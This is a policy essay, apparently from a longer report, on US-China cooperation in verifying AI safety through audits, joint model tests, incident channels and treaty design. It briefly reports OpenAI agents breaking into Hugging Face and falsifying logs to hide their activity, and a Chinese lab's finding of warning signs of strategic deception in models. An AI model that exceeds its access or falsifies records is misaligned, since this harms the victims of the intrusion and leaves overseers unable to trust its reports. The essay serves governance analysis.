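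Missile inspectors could confirm that a missile had been destroyed, but AI auditors who watch a company delete a model can't be sure that it hasn't kept a copy. This is why the draft treaty with the 10²⁴ limit, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), relies heavily on tracking chips, the closest equivalent in AI to nuclear material. Iraq's record suggests that counting declared chips would not settle the hardest question, which is whether there are undeclared ones.

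Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to outside inspection than it looks. Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years at the gate of a private American factory, and the PCAOB inspects private audit firms in dozens of countries. Companies will accept a great deal of inspection if their government or customers require it.

The speed of AI development is harder to deal with. Last year's audit file is still evidence about last year's accounts, and a missile that took a decade to develop will be much the same at the next inspection. The PCAOB gave accounting firms a year to fix any weaknesses in their quality control before making them public, but several generations of AI models can be released and replaced in that time.

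Joint experiments seem to carry over best to AI, since they need no prior agreement on who is trustworthy. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, note that the superpowers worked together on inspection techniques during the Cold War, and propose that American and Chinese experts exchange methods for probing models for help with biological and chemical weapons. The 1988 nuclear test experiment also shows how to begin, because each side measured something the other had agreed to let it measure. The weapons laboratories did similar work, but a spying scandal ended it within a few months. In 1988, both leaders wanted a treaty and were willing to defend it at home, while the laboratories' programme had few defenders outside the laboratories.

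## Ways the United States and China could use audits together

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists took their own measurements at each other's test sites. Many people who write about AI doubt that Washington and Beijing would allow this, and suggest using an intermediary instead.

### The case for a go-between

Brundage and colleagues make the case for independent auditors in an appendix to their audit plan. Competition between countries pushes developers to cut corners on safety, they argue, and governments without verified information about each other race harder. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

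1. The two governments won't let each other examine their AI laboratories closely.
2. Both could trust an independent auditor.
3. The auditor could confirm that developers in both countries keep rules the governments have agreed on.
4. Knowing this would reduce the pressure on each side to cut corners.

AI laboratories might not stay closed to rivals, since arms control has included mutual inspections of missile factories. Brundage and colleagues mention this precedent themselves, and say they assume refusal only to prepare for the harder case. If the governments turned out to be more open, they would have less need for an intermediary. But a government that wants to protect its secrets may also refuse any auditor who reports to its rival. To meet that objection, the auditor would have to keep the evidence and give the rival only a conclusion, such as "the company ran this test before release".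 Some conclusions are sensitive too. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits of a developer's security will reassure other countries that hostile actors can't steal its models, but if the United States and China shared those reports, each might be informing the government most likely to attempt the theft.

Trust in the auditor is currently the weakest part of the argument. METR is American, a Chinese auditor would have to help Chinese intelligence if asked, and the obvious third countries belong to a testing network that excludes China. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors to government ones partly because private auditors are less likely to open politically motivated investigations, but independence from the state is much harder to establish in China. The best reply is that neither government has to trust the whole organisation. A Chinese and an American team could examine the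 same evidence and sign the same statement. Dong, the Tsinghua scholar, wants third parties to run tests that others can repeat, so that sceptics can check the results without having to trust the tester. Such tests work well for published models but only partly for closed ones.

Audits could confirm that the United States and China are following agreed rules, but the two governments have agreed on hardly any, and a company's auditor can't see what an army is training. Governments could write rules that auditors can check, such as requiring named companies to test, before release, whether their models could help someone make biological weapons. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere, concludes that governments could verify many possible agreements without speculative technology. An agreement that left out military laboratories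 would be less useful, but it would still have some value while commercial companies build most of the leading models.

It's also unclear whether verified information would reassure either government, and reassurance only helps governments that would rather hold back together than win. Suppose an auditor reported that a Chinese developer had kept every rule and had an unreleased model as good as the best American one. The United States would probably speed up its own development. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* accepts that the lack of robust verification feeds talk of an inevitable arms race, but reports no clear consensus on how far a working system would change decisions. An auditor could reduce the risk of acceleration by reporting on safety practices and leaving out performance, although a report that a model had crossed a danger threshold would reveal both.

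The argument can still hold if its claim about closed laboratories is false, but the other three claims must all be true. If each has an illustrative 70% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 34%. A low probability isn't a reason to give up, because the governments can try less demanding forms of cooperation without accepting the whole argument.

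### Five arrangements, from least to most demanding

| Arrangement | Needed first | What exists in December 2026 | Likeliest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of test methods | Technical experts on both sides; agreement on what stays secret | Unofficial expert dialogues; an American plan for an official exchange | The talks drift to trade and chips |
| Each side audits its own companies and shares summaries | Audits for the same dangers; reports that reach the government | Six American companies have promised to hire auditors; China has filing rules, mostly about content | Flattering summaries that nobody can check |
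| Joint tests of agreed models | Common models and questions; shared logs | Tests by an international network without China | A quarrel over scores, or a spying scandal |
| Auditors both sides accept | Accreditation; legal permission to see secrets | Assessors inside American companies; nothing that both governments recognise | One government withdraws access |
| International agency with inspectors | A treaty, and a right of entry | Proposals by researchers | Undeclared sites; a great power leaves |

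The two governments don't have to take these steps in order. For example, they could jointly test published models before either has a working audit system at home.

### Exchanging test methods

Christina Knight and Scott Singer argue in *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, that the two countries should share how they look for dangers but not what they find. Under their proposal, officials would discuss how to organise a red team (a group that attacks a model's safeguards to expose weaknesses) or how to use other AI models as the attackers. Each country would keep secret the specific tricks that work, since a rival could use them to improve its own models.

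Their clearest example is a laboratory study of biological risk. Researchers with varying levels of expertise work in a controlled biosafety facility, some with an AI model's help and some with only the published literature, and the organisers measure whether the AI makes them faster or more accurate. American and Chinese officials could compare safety protocols and the harmless substances that stand in for dangerous ones, without revealing how they got the model to help. Knight and Singer similarly would allow officials to discuss safeguards such as content filters and usage restrictions, but not anything that requires access to a model's inner workings.

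China would probably receive more expertise than it gave, since technical research on frontier safety is well established in the United States and newer in China (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). But China would have some know-how to share. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 models across seven areas of risk in 2025 and found warning signs of strategic deception in several. Americans would benefit from better Chinese safeguards because anyone can download Chinese models. In US government research that Knight and Singer cite, one version of DeepSeek's R1 accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models.

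Each side would also learn where the other is weak. Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, gave this as a reason to hold talks. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she asks whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". Her remark would give Chinese delegates who read it a good reason to say as little as possible.

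In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) assessed areas of research by whether sharing them could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give someone a chance to do harm. They judged shared protocols and research on verification suitable for cooperation. Auditors in the two countries would also need shared protocols to understand each other's reports.

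The United States sent technical experts to the 2024 talks in Geneva, but China sent diplomats who wanted to discuss chip controls, and the two delegations failed to engage with each other's points. The current dialogue started inside trade negotiations, so it could easily fail in the same way.

### Auditing at home and sharing summaries

As a next step up, each government could have its own companies audited under its own rules and give the other a short summary of the results. No foreigner would see a model or enter an office, so the secrecy and export rules would cause much less trouble. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls cooperation "parallel" when each side adopts safety measures for its own reasons and keeps the other informed. Shared summaries would suit that approach.

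A useful audit summary would name the model and version, the dates, the dangers the auditor looked for, the access and assurance level, and whatever the company withheld. Washington would learn whether Chinese developers test their models' ability to help with pathogens, which the Chinese filing system doesn't show. Beijing would learn whether outside auditors find that American companies keep their promises under the White House Accord. Neither government could write such a summary now, because the Accord's auditors will report to company boards and Chinese regulators mostly read assessments of forbidden content.

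The inspected side would also choose the evidence, an arrangement American accounting inspectors refused to accept from China for more than a decade. A reader can still learn something from the pattern of results. Suppose an honest government reports a serious failing in one summary out of five, and a dishonest government never reports one. An honest government would produce ten clean summaries in a row only about 11% of the time. Someone who began with even odds that the other side was honest should, after ten clean summaries, put the chance that it is honest at about 10%. An admitted failure would build more trust than a long run of clean summaries, at least until the inspected side realised this and began admitting small failures to appear honest.

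### What the incident channel depends on

An incident notice is the shortest summary one government could send the other, and Trump and Xi have already agreed on a channel for it. But Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that each country first needs a reporting system at home, under which its big AI developers must tell the government when something goes badly wrong. Washington and Beijing would also have to settle which cases are grave enough to pass on, and would probably need technical staff to handle the notices.

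Neither country fully has such a system. No US federal law imposes a general duty on AI developers to report incidents. California's law does, but companies normally have 15 days to report, and they report to the state rather than the federal government. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese hospital's network but harms no patients. The company might not have to report it at all, and if it did, it could wait two weeks to tell California officials. The hospital would probably notice much sooner, so the Chinese government could learn of the break-in and take it for an attack before the US government knew there had been an accident.

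Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. This duty falls mainly on the operator of the damaged network, so it is more likely to reveal an attack on China than an accident abroad caused by a Chinese developer's AI agent.

Companies may not know what happened in an incident involving their own AI. VOA, citing Reuters, reports that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs to try to hide their activity. If an American official had passed on an account based on those logs, it could have been wrong, and a suspicious reader in Beijing would have taken the error for a lie. METR and another researcher examined the break-in for OpenAI, and similar outside investigators could check a company's account before one government sent it to the other, or soon afterwards.

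The threshold for sending a notice is also undecided. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. OpenAI's break-in at the Australian government portal would have met Triolo's test had it happened in China, but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would have officials sending awkward notices often, but it would give them practice, whereas under a high one the first real message might come during a crisis, between people who had never used the line. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, would want both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that touched nuclear command systems.

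Washington and Moscow built on the Cold War hotline in 1987, when they agreed to set up better-staffed Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the State Department and the Soviet defence ministry. In 2013 they extended the centres' work to cyber crises. Barack Obama used the link on 31 October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about election interference, according to War on the Rocks. The publication also notes that confidence-building measures have a modest benefit even without goodwill, because once two rivals are used to certain behaviour from each other, a departure from it can serve as an early warning. If Beijing sent a notice every month and then stopped, Washington would know to ask why.

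### Testing the same models together

American and Chinese institutes could each run the same tests on the same models. Two open-weight models, one from each country, would be easiest to test, since neither side would need permission and no company would have to hand over secrets. Each side could write half of the questions, so that neither could complain that the other had written the whole test.

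If CAISI and a Chinese laboratory tested the same model, the two countries could learn whether their testing methods produce similar results. If the scores were close, each could read the other's later reports with some idea of the likely error. Each would also see how skilled the other's testers are and, from their test questions, which risks worry them. The two sides would have to share their code and logs, as institutes from friendly countries did in their pilot.

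Some influential Chinese scholars want something close to this. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey from May, reports that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" but proposed technical exchanges on evaluation and "joint or parallel scenario exercises". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports reciprocal exchanges of evaluation and red-teaming methods, but wrote that China would not accept being "folded passively" into assessment or compliance frameworks that the United States defines alone. That objection would apply to a joint test built entirely on CAISI's question sets.

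Neither side could show the other the most useful test questions, which concern pathogens and hacking, so a joint test would have to begin with harmless substitutes. It would also leave out the strongest models. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos, and Triolo considers giving Chinese institutions such access "politically radioactive" in Washington. A joint test would therefore reveal little about the most dangerous models, but it would be good practice for measuring them.

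### Auditors that both governments accept

For closed models, each government would have to trust the findings of someone with access inside the other country's companies. Under mutual recognition, an accredited Chinese auditor would examine Alibaba, an accredited American one would examine Anthropic, and each government would accept both reports. Alternatively, an auditor from a third country could work in both countries. Either way, the two governments would first have to legally permit the auditors to see information that their export and secrecy rules protect.

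Knight and Singer suggest that the British AI Security Institute could discuss AI risk management with the United States and with China, and continue those talks when relations worsen. They do not propose that it conduct audits, and it would have trouble auditing developers in either country. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first showing it to the institute, and a Chinese developer would question giving its training records to an agency of one of Washington's closest intelligence partners.

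A mixed team might do better. Each government could nominate some of the auditors, a third country could supply the chair, and both governments could receive the same report at the same time, including any dissent. The team could still examine only what the companies and their governments let it see. But each government would get findings about closed models from people it had helped choose, and would learn more than it could from the other's summaries. The auditors would learn far more than either government, so both governments would worry about how the auditors used that information.

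The most likely failure is that the team finds something bad and one government stops letting it in. Readers would then have an old favourable report and no way to tell whether it was still accurate. The auditors could guard against this by regularly publishing the date of their last full access, so that readers would be warned if the date stopped changing. METR already does something similar at Anthropic when it lists the kinds of evidence it was not free to discuss. No Chinese company is known to have let in outside auditors on comparable terms.

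### An international agency with inspectors

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could develop. National AI safety institutes would first run evaluations and build their network. Governments would then use AI summits to agree on safeguards, and the agency would monitor whether members kept them. Finally, the agency would try out audits and inspections of data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and help members share the benefits of AI.

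As an incentive to accept inspections, a companion agreement would let only countries whose regulation the agency had certified import the most advanced chips. That might work well on a country that has no other supplier, but the incentive is weakening for China. On 20 November Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it is allowed to buy, and attributed this to Chinese efforts to build their own, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. He thinks those efforts are many years behind. Washington is also tightening its restrictions rather than offering to ease them in exchange for inspections, and a government that doesn't expect to get the chips has no reason to admit inspectors to obtain them.

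Belfield assumes that AI progress will continue to depend on very large amounts of computing power in a few visible places, and says the case for the agency would be much weaker if developers learned to spread training across many sites. Developers have been getting better at spreading training in this way.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead the coalition from the start. It would halt the advance of dangerous AI abilities while leaving today's safe applications in use. Such a treaty would give each side the most assurance but also require it to reveal the most, including where its data centres are and roughly what they do. The nuclear precedent suggests that it would fail over military laboratories. The recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons sites out of ordinary international inspection, and the two leading AI powers would be tempted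 to exempt their laboratories in the same way. Trump has also said he opposes any form of "globalist regulation" of AI, so an agency with inspectors has little chance while he is president.

### How much the relationship can bear

American analysts disagree most sharply over whether the talks should aim at commitments at all. In the Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for regular exchanges between technical experts, with no bargaining. They would exclude chip controls, Chinese open-weight models and access to American models from the talks. They cite as a precedent the 2024 statement on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. In their account, Biden and Xi had each already decided on the policy for his own reasons, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

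They argued partly against Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, who wanted safety agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI and "modest constraints" on America's. They also thought Triolo was too ambitious in hoping that the governments would use the next phase to define red lines on issues such as AI-enabled hacking, biosecurity and model theft.

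Their approach can't collapse over an accusation of cheating, since nobody has promised anything. It should work for measures that benefit a country whatever its rival does, such as better filters against bioweapons requests. It does little for measures that would make a country give up its lead, because a government won't take those without knowing what its rival is doing. Audits would be most valuable for these measures, but the Brookings proposal puts that stage off until the parties have built up some trust.

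McGuire has since become more cautious. On a panel reported by VOA, he said the modest results of September's summit may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks a treaty is very unlikely, but he told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him room to approve talks, according to The Straits Times. If both are right, Trump's confidence makes talks easier, but China's belief that it can catch up gives it a reason not to accept limits.

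Dong would start building shared methods before trust exists, and thinks checking has to be "continuous, independent and jointly designed" because a one-off certificate isn't enough. Similarly, Shih and colleagues want research, done with officials and companies, on verification tools that both countries trust, so that the tools are ready if more capable AI calls for bolder agreements. This is compatible with the Brookings proposal for the next year or two, since experts can develop tools before anyone promises to use them.

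The Asia Society Center for China Analysis expects a mix of technical channels between expert bodies, political oversight of those channels, and narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one to two years. The confidence-building measures would start with cybersecurity and biological misuse. This seems the most realistic forecast, but it depends on each government first deciding which agency is in charge.

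Some of the easier suggested steps have already happened. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) proposed putting AI on the agenda of a leaders' summit and opening an official dialogue on its military uses. Trump and Xi have since discussed AI at three meetings, but the military dialogue has not begun. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wanted the presidents to issue a joint statement after the September dialogue to help buy time for AI safety, but they issued two separate ones.

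### Starting without China, or without the United States

A group of American allies has already begun testing models together, and could go on to accredit auditors and recognise one another's reports. Belfield's plan puts agreements with adversaries last. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a US-led coalition to shape AI rules, which governments discussed at the G7 this year. Friendly countries would settle technical questions faster, and China could later join a system that had been shown to work. But the longer the allies worked without China, the more their system would look to Beijing like the sort of framework Cai warned about. They would also learn nothing about what happens inside Chinese companies beyond what they can learn from published models.

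Beijing officially prefers UN-centred rules that give developing countries more say and more access. At a UN session on AI governance this summer, Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global governance system and guaranteed access for developing countries, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Safety was on the agenda alongside economic opportunities and the gap between rich and poor countries.

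China has also founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its agreement in Shanghai on 16 July, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards. The leadership was still undecided when SESEC published *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, a European briefing on Chinese standards policy. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil, Belarus, Cuba and ten African states among the founders. *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), from Tsinghua's CISS, highlights 5,000 training places for people from developing countries and the stronger voice that the organisation gives the Global South.

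The ministry's account of the signing mentions no inspections or audits, but the organisation's main functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source AI, according to RCC, a body of communications authorities from former Soviet states. Its members could therefore agree on a safety test for the open-weight models they download, and Chinese developers who want users in those countries would have a reason to pass it. American companies also have customers in Brazil and Indonesia, so a common rule for government purchases could affect them even if the United States did not sign it.

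Chinese scholars differ on how much to involve other countries. Cai opposes a closed club of technological powers, and Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would take the understanding on nuclear weapons to Britain, France, Russia and the UN. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the capacity and resources to lead the world to effective governance.

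The think tank has a point about audits. A group without China can't check Chinese laboratories, and one without the United States can't check the country with most of the world's computing power. Either group could still usefully prepare by writing standards, training auditors and testing published models. The danger is that two sets of standards become entrenched and companies choose the easier one. MacCarthy and Schonander want both organisations kept separate from the bilateral dialogue, which would at least stop a dispute in one from ending the others.

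### Leaving an agreement

Governments sign arms treaties partly because they can leave them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed treaties on weapons, climate and the ozone layer and found none with conditions for ending once its purpose was achieved. Most do cover members that want to leave early. START allowed a country to withdraw with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests, and New START cut the notice to three months. The United States used a similar clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

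Finke considers a limit on the computing power used for AI training, signed by the NATO countries and China. A country outside the agreement could buy enough chips to catch up. Based on the quickest construction so far, it would need at least about four months to build a frontier data centre, so Finke recommends requiring four months' notice of withdrawal. Members would then have time to respond before the outsider caught up. In a study of 86 international agreements, about 72% had longer notice periods. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

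The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose the conditions for raising the limit. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but developers who expected the limit to lapse could use the last year to buy chips and prepare their largest training run to start as soon as it ended.

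An exit clause would probably make both governments more willing to sign, since neither would be giving up its freedom permanently. It would not protect against a country that cheats without giving notice. The auditors' job would be hardest during the notice period, when the departing country is still bound by the rules but has every reason to prepare to break them. If the auditors lost access on the day notice was given, the other side would have no audits for the four months that the rules still applied. The agreement would have to guarantee their access until the last day. It would also have to settle in advance who holds their files afterward, since the auditors would still know what they had read.
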